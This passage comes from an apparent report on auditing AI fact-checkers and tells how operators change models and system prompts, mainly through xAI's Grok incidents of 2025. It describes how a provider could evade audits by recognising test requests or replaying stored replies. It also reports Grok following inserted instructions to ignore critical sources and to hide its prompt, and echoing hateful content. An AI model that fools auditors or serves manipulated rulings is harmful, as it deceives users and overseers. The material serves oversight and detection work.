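A provider could easily recognise an auditor who sends the prompt "x" every hour. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by using questions from real chats and sending each one only once. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same question on her own copy of the model. She then ranks the endpoint's answer among them by how predictable its words are to that copy. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. If its answers to 100 questions cluster at one end, the endpoint differs from her copy in some way.

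This test reliably detected hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety rules. It mostly missed 8-bit quantisation, which changes answers very little. The auditor also needs a copy of the model, so she can't use the test on a closed one.

Other tests check whether a company is selling one model under another's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official versions. A small company that buys access through an unofficial reseller may not know which model is producing its fact-checks.

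Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, devised a test for such resellers, which they call relays. The auditor asks a model to choose at random from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so its choices form a recognisable pattern. The researchers tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 recent models for another, and they detected most substitutions with 250 requests. For the four models they priced, each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The auditor needs access to the official endpoint, but not to the model itself.

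### What an alarm leaves open

All these tests respond to differences in output, including trivial ones. When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, model equality testing flagged it every time because each answer was missing a space at the start. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it only about a fifth of the time.

A test for model changes can also raise an alarm when only the model's instructions have changed. Miao and colleagues added a neutral persona or a long neutral text to GPT-6 Sol's instructions, and their test raised an alarm in all 100 audits of each version. A fact-checker's users may want to know about such changes too, but an alarm alone doesn't show that the operator has replaced the model.

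Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose every systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause. Researchers who need to repeat an experiment have good reason to want this. The library post addresses a narrower question, whether the system now judges claims differently. A changed response to "x" can't answer that. When the auditor in the previous section supplied the same documents on both dates, the rulings barely changed, and the evidence suggested that the search had caused the reversal. If a tracking service had also reported a new model on 7 March, many people would have blamed the model, probably wrongly.

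It makes more sense to use these tests as an inexpensive first check. If they indicate a change, the auditor can run a panel of test claims with stored documents to find out whether the rulings changed too. She needs results from the same panel before the change for comparison, so she should save a baseline when she starts monitoring.

### When the product changes but the endpoint doesn't

A product can also get worse while its endpoint stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three product changes that didn't affect the API or the model's weights (its parameters). According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Willison (2026), one change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an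 hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful.

An auditor who tracked the API would have seen nothing wrong during those six weeks. An automated fact-checker has similar software around its model, plus a search tool, so it can change in the same way. For example, the unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 affected the bot on X, and tests of xAI's endpoints might well have missed them.

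### How a provider could defeat the tests

A provider could recognise test requests and send them to the old model, or store its old replies to "x" and repeat them. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because other requests could expose the inconsistency and the discovery would damage the provider more than an undisclosed update. That seems right for a large company with many customers watching, but a reseller that can close and reopen under another name has less to lose.

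A provider can also make testing harder without cheating. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. OpenAI may have had reasons unrelated to testing, but anyone requesting one token at a time through OpenRouter had to stop or pay for more tokens.

Auditors can reduce the risk by varying their prompts and using several accounts, but a pass still doesn't prove that the provider serves every customer the same model.

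### Anthropic's faults of 2025

Some changes surprise even the company that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September of that year:

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
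| Token selection | Late August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

An error like the token-selection fault could reverse a ruling. If a model has to choose between "false" and "true" and favours "false", dropping the most likely token leaves only "true". The reader would see the opposite ruling, although the weights, instructions and evidence were all the same.

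Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, the company announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes and taken steps to fix them.

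Outside tests would probably also have missed the routing fault at first. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, so an auditor who sent one request an hour would have had about an 18% chance of hitting it on a given day (1 − 0.992²⁴), and one odd reply in 24 would hardly have changed the average. A test would have had a better chance in the worst hour, on 31 August, when the share reached 16%. These methods are much better at detecting a change that affects every request than one that affects a few.

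Anthropic also stated that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or the time of day. Outsiders could check this by comparing an endpoint's replies to border inputs at busy and quiet hours. If the provider switched to a cheaper model every evening, the mix of answers should change then too.

### Proving which model ran

A cryptographic proof could replace these statistical tests. The provider would first publish a commitment to its model, a short hash-like code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it would supply a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that input. An outsider could check the proof without seeing the weights. She would only need to compare the commitments behind the two rulings to find out whether the model changed between 3 and 10 March.

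The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, is far more efficient, but Chauvin and colleagues report that it still needs several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. The proofs are a manageable size, at about 200 kilobytes each. At three minutes per proof, one machine would need about nine and a half years to prove the answers to the 1.67 million requests that Renault and colleagues first counted, and the models behind popular chatbots are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters.

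An operator could prove a random sample of its answers instead of all of them. A 1% sample would cut the nine and a half years to about five weeks. Outsiders would have to choose the sample after the operator had published its answers. Otherwise, the operator could run the promised model only for the answers it expected to prove. A tamper-evident log would help, because the operator couldn't swap an answer after learning that it was in the sample.

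TOPLOC, introduced in 2025, avoids most of the computation because it doesn't produce a full mathematical proof. While the model runs, the provider records a compact fingerprint of its intermediate calculations. A checker with the same weights reruns the answer and compares the two fingerprints, using a type of hash that tolerates small rounding differences. Token-DiFR, also from 2025, compares the endpoint's tokens with those from a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. If both run the same model, their tokens should be nearly identical. Both methods suit open models, but only the company or an auditor it trusts with the weights could check a closed one.

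zkLLM and TOPLOC also need the provider's cooperation, and a provider that benefits from quiet changes has little reason to offer it. A regulator or a large customer could make proofs a condition of doing business. They would need to specify carefully what the proofs cover, since a proof about the weights alone would still hold if the operator rewrote the system prompt overnight.

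## Changes to instructions and criteria

An operator can reverse thousands of rulings overnight without touching the model, because an edit to the system prompt takes effect with the next request. The operator can also change its other criteria, such as which sources it trusts and how it defines its labels. Small edits of each kind could affect the library claim and many others:

| What the operator edits | Old rule | New rule | Rulings that could change |
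|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rely on official reports | Rely on official reports that cover the whole period | Claims checked against a partial report |
| Source list | Local newspapers count as evidence | Only national newspapers count | Claims that only the local press has covered |
| Label definition | "False" means the evidence contradicts the claim | "False" means the evidence doesn't support the claim | Claims with too little evidence either way |

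The effect of the new label definition is the easiest to predict. If the system lacks evidence on 150 of 1,000 claims, it will label all 150 "false" instead of "not enough evidence", even though it finds the same documents and reads them in the same way.

Changing a model's internal workings takes more effort than changing its instructions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how Anthropic had to find the parts of Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and then amplify them, to give a version of the model an obsession with the bridge. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute says of instructions that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" the responses. This happened with Grok several times that year.

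### February 2025: sources to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and in various conversations it named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation. On 23 February, users reported a new line in its system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They had found it by asking Grok to show its reasoning. xAI hasn't said when the line went in, but Grok 3 had been out for only about a week, and the company removed the line once users pointed it out.

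Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI for changing the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) quotes him as saying that the system was "working as it should", because xAI let users read the prompts. That openness did expose the change, but users caught it rather than the company's reviewers. The prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that Babuschkin described this as a precaution against including the prompt in answers by accident.

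The instruction removed evidence rather than dictating a ruling, so Grok could reason soundly from the remaining sources and still reach the wrong answer. A reader who opened every cited page would have found nothing wrong.

By 13 April, Grok had again stopped naming the two men, and replied that identifying the largest source of misinformation was difficult. The Decoder got this answer from both Grok 2 and Grok 3, even after rewording the question, and inferred that xAI had deliberately changed something. This is plausible because the two models could share instructions. But they could also share search results, which weeks of news about the February incident may have changed.

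### 14 May 2025: an unauthorised change

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. For several hours, the bot answered questions on many subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. When one user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, the reply didn't mention baseball.

Users noticed at once because the replies were so irrelevant. If the new instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have had reason to suspect it. Somebody later deleted many of the replies, so an auditor who hadn't saved them would have lost the evidence.

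xAI commented late the next day. In its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the company said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated its policies. It didn't identify the person responsible or publish the altered text. Grok gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it claimed was the new wording, but Platformer warns against trusting it, since chatbots invent things about themselves too.

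The statement also contained three promises:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. Somebody had circumvented the existing review process.
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### July 2025: two sets of instructions

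xAI changed Grok's instructions twice within a few days in July, and only the first set appeared in its public repository. Over the weekend of 4 July, it added a line telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another line said that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. For an automated fact-checker, the line about the media is a rule of evidence, because it lowers the weight of news reports compared with other sources, such as posts on X.

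The second change came at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when a software update restored old instructions to Grok. On 8 July, the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The faulty update ran for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Users had been sharing screenshots, and xAI said it had noticed the problem itself that morning.

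xAI apologised and blamed three of the old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others directed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. In xAI's account, Grok followed them by echoing whatever hatred was already in a thread. The company removed the old code and published a new prompt.

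Simon Willison at first suspected the publicly readable lines from the holiday weekend. xAI's explanation has better support, because its engineers removed instructions and reran the system to see which ones mattered. But outsiders couldn't repeat that experiment on the live bot.

The instructions may not be the whole explanation either. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small prompt change wouldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk partly agreed, writing on 12 July that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). An instruction that is harmless with one model can therefore be disastrous with another, so an operator needs to retest its criteria whenever it changes the model.

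### What became of xAI's promises

xAI had broken the promise to publish its prompts within two months. The instruction about offending people was missing from the whole history of its published prompts, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. He noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically when it took effect.

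The other promises are harder to assess. A software update introduced the July fault, and xAI didn't say whether anyone had reviewed the instructions that came with it. The monitoring team, if it was working that night, did not stop the bot until the following afternoon.

By late 2026, the public prompts were badly out of date. On 23 September, xAI's GitHub page gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the repository's last update, although the company had updated three other repositories on 10 September. It seems very likely that Grok's instructions had changed in those ten months, since xAI changed them several times in one month of 2025. The public could still give feedback, and the page listed 66 open comments and 27 proposed edits, but there was little sign that anyone at xAI was acting on them. The company has released the prompts of its programming tool, Grok Build, but these don't help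 someone check a ruling on X.

The Grokipedia freeze of 2026 suggests that the problem extends beyond prompts. DiResta and Robertson found that Grok had been approving 76.5% of suggested factual corrections before it stopped ruling on them. For anyone suggesting a correction, this was a major change of criteria, and xAI didn't announce it.

### Other operators

Few other companies publish their prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only Anthropic and xAI did so, with nothing comparable from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. By April 2026, Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products.

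Anthropic has published those prompts since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes. The published versions cover its website and mobile apps but not its API. They also omit the descriptions of the tools the model can use. This is a serious gap for a fact-checker, because a search tool's description may include rules about when to search and which results to prefer.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, so regulators could compare prompts over time, but users couldn't.

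### What a published prompt can show

When an operator keeps every version of its prompt, software can mark each word that changed between two dates. Willison did this for Claude by turning Anthropic's page of prompts into dated files. In July 2025 he also followed xAI's attempts to stop Grok 4 from searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI published a new line requiring "independent analysis" and an instruction not to search for information about Grok's own identity. It later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, an edit too small for anyone to have identified from Grok's answers.

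A published prompt also lets readers object to a rule before it affects a ruling about them. In May 2025, Newsday found an instruction in xAI's repository that Grok should be "extremely skeptical" and not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* described the published prompts as essentially technical and reported no evidence that they influenced content. That seems too generous, because an instruction about which authorities to doubt is a criterion for judging claims. In the same month, Grok noted that "mainstream sources" often cite the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and said it was sceptical of that figure. The similar wording would have given an auditor good reason to test whether the instruction caused the reply, though it doesn't prove that it did.

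Publishing instructions doesn't prove that the bot uses them or that they are complete, and xAI's July fault involved instructions that weren't in the repository. An operator may also add instructions that outsiders never see. When Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, it gave the correct date, which he hadn't supplied. It did so even when he provided his own system prompt, so OpenAI was evidently adding another one. The date is harmless and helps in checking a claim about "this year", but an operator could use the same method to add a list of sources to ignore.

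Some people try to get the real prompt by asking the chatbot for it. If differently worded requests produce exactly the same text, as happened when Willison questioned ChatGPT's study mode, the text is probably genuine, because an invented prompt would tend to vary. Even then, the source can be unclear. One user obtained what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, but Willison pointed out that the system might have found the ordinary version's prompt on the web.

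Running the published prompt through the API and comparing the answers with the bot's wouldn't settle the question either, because the answers can differ for reasons other than the prompt.

### Detecting a change from the answers

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test to detect changes to instructions without seeing the instructions. They had GPT-4o write five open-ended questions on a topic such as religion, and collected several answers to each question before and after a change to the prompt. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaged the lists in each set, and measured how similar the two averages were. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, it shuffled the answers between the two sets, much as log-probability tracking does.

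When the new prompt gave the model a religious identity, the test detected 222 of 231 changes across three models and raised 3 false alarms in 69 comparisons where the prompt had not changed. It did better when the prompt gave the model a belief in a particular conspiracy theory but told it not to mention that belief, even though the questions were about politics in general. In an experiment with Grok 4's real system prompt, the test caught all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged cases.

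These prompts gave the model a whole worldview, so the results may not hold for a small edit to a source list. The test also can't show which way the answers moved or whether any ruling changed, and an auditor who suspects that a fact-checker has begun to favour one party needs to know both.

### Paired claims

For a paired-claim test, the auditor writes pairs of claims that differ only in the person or party they name. One pair might be "The mayor, a member of the Blue Party, closed 12 of the city's 40 libraries in 2025" and the same sentence about a mayor from the Red Party. She uses invented politicians and gives the system stored documents that also differ only in the party's name.

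When she tests Grok's public replies, she can't supply the documents, so she has to use real claims and match them as closely as she can, for example by subject and degree of exaggeration. The match can be imperfect because she compares each claim's new ruling with its earlier one.

Suppose she has 100 pairs with rulings from before a suspected change, and she submits them to the system again. A ruling becomes more lenient if it changes from "false" to "true", and stricter if it changes the other way.

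| Claims about | More lenient | Stricter | Unchanged | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Party | 12 | 3 | 85 | 0.035 |
| Red Party | 5 | 6 | 89 | 1 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, which uses only the rulings that changed. If the system is the same on both dates, a ruling that flips by chance is as likely to become lenient as strict, like a coin toss. The probability of three or fewer "stricter" results in 15 tosses is

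(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 1.76%.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get none, one, two and three. Doubling the resulting probability, as in the earlier two-sided test, gives a p of about 0.035. The Red Party's 11 changes split 5 and 6, which is as even as possible, so p is 1.

The auditor has to test the difference between the parties directly before concluding that the system now favours the Blue Party. In the table, only the Blue Party's rulings changed significantly, but that result could be partly due to luck, and 11 changes are too few to rule out a modest shift for the Red Party.

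She can do this by checking which party each pair's change favoured. Suppose no pair had changes to both of its claims, so that 26 pairs changed. The Blue Party gained in 18 of them, 12 because its own claim got a more lenient ruling and 6 because the Red Party's claim got a stricter one. The Red Party gained in the other 8 (3 + 5). The same coin-toss calculation for an 18 to 8 split gives a p of about 0.076, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 36 to 16 and p would be below 0.01, so the sensible next step is to collect more pairs.

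Random flips make the test less sensitive. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiments, 7% to 11% of verdicts changed on identical requests, close to the 15% and 11% here. Asking about each claim several times on each date and using the most common ruling would reduce this noise. Even a clear result could come from a new model rather than from changed instructions or criteria.

### When a shift is a correction

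A shift in one party's favour can also mean that the operator has removed an earlier bias. Whether it has depends on how the system treated the two parties before:

| | Blue claims ruled false | Red claims ruled false | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, before | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| System A, after | 51 | 46 | 5 |
| System B, before | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| System B, after | 36 | 46 | 10 |

Both systems made the changes in the example above, which gave the Blue Party a net gain of 9 rulings and the Red Party a net loss of 1. The changes reduced unequal treatment in system A but created it in system B. An auditor who began testing only after hearing a rumour of bias would have no earlier rulings for comparison, so they couldn't tell the two cases apart.

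This reasoning works only if the paired claims are equally true, as they are with invented politicians and matching documents. With real claims, the system might have ruled more Blue claims false because more of them were false, so the auditor should ask reviewers to check the changed rulings against the evidence without telling them which ruling is newer.

Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and presented his plans for it as a correction of this kind. He might have been right about some rulings. An operator that makes such a claim could test whether the new rulings match the evidence better than the old ones, but xAI doesn't seem to have published such a test for the July instructions.

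### Capture

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed standards requiring AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning false statements that a system could reasonably have avoided. They also proposed institutions to judge whether systems complied, but warned that political interests could capture the mechanisms for judging truth and use them for censorship and propaganda. Control of a body that can declare statements false becomes more valuable as more people trust it.

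Musk controls the company that writes Grok's criteria and is also the subject of many disputed claims, so an interested party would not need to gain influence over the fact-checker from outside. Babuschkin said Musk had no part in the February change. But the change would have protected two particular people, and outsiders had only the company's word for who had ordered it.

Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at detecting capture. If 1% of all claims concern the operator's owner, and the operator makes every ruling on them wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, which a tester could easily mistake for chance. Auditors should therefore test accuracy separately on claims about the owner, major customers and governments.

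The writer Max Read, whom Platformer quotes, thinks that attempts at control may defeat themselves. Once people see that an owner can dictate a chatbot's answers, they may become as suspicious of it as they are of a newspaper or cable channel. This can happen only if people notice the interference. The May change was easy to notice because Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball, but a competent manipulator would slightly alter only the relevant rulings.

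A government regulator with the power to approve criteria would become a new target for capture. It seems safer to have several independent fact-checkers, each with published criteria, so that no single body decides what counts as true. They would not be fully independent, though, because many products run on the same few companies' models, and a change to one of those models could affect every product that uses it.

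### Should operators publish all their criteria?

The February incident is the best argument for disclosure. Because users could read the instruction, they found it quickly, and xAI removed it. Disclosure may also deter abuse, since an employee who knows journalists will read a new instruction has a reason not to write it. Disclosed instructions also let someone who disputes a ruling argue that the operator broke its own rule, which is much easier than proving that the system is biased.

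The main argument against publishing the criteria is that people will adapt their claims to them. Suppose a fact-checker rates a figure "true" if it is within 20% of the correct one. A politician who knows this can say that 14 libraries closed when the number was 12, an exaggeration of about 17%, and still get a "true" ruling.

Keeping the threshold secret would hardly stop him, because he could find it by asking about 13, 14 and 15 closures. But his voters wouldn't know that "true" allowed so much exaggeration. If the operator published the threshold, voters could object to it, or at least give the label less weight. The case for publishing definitions, thresholds and source preferences is much stronger than the case against it.

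Operators still have reason to keep their rules for detecting manipulation secret. On the day a rule takes effect, an operator could add a random string to its text and publish only a hash of the result. When it retires the rule, it could release the text and the string so that anyone could confirm the rule hadn't changed in the meantime.
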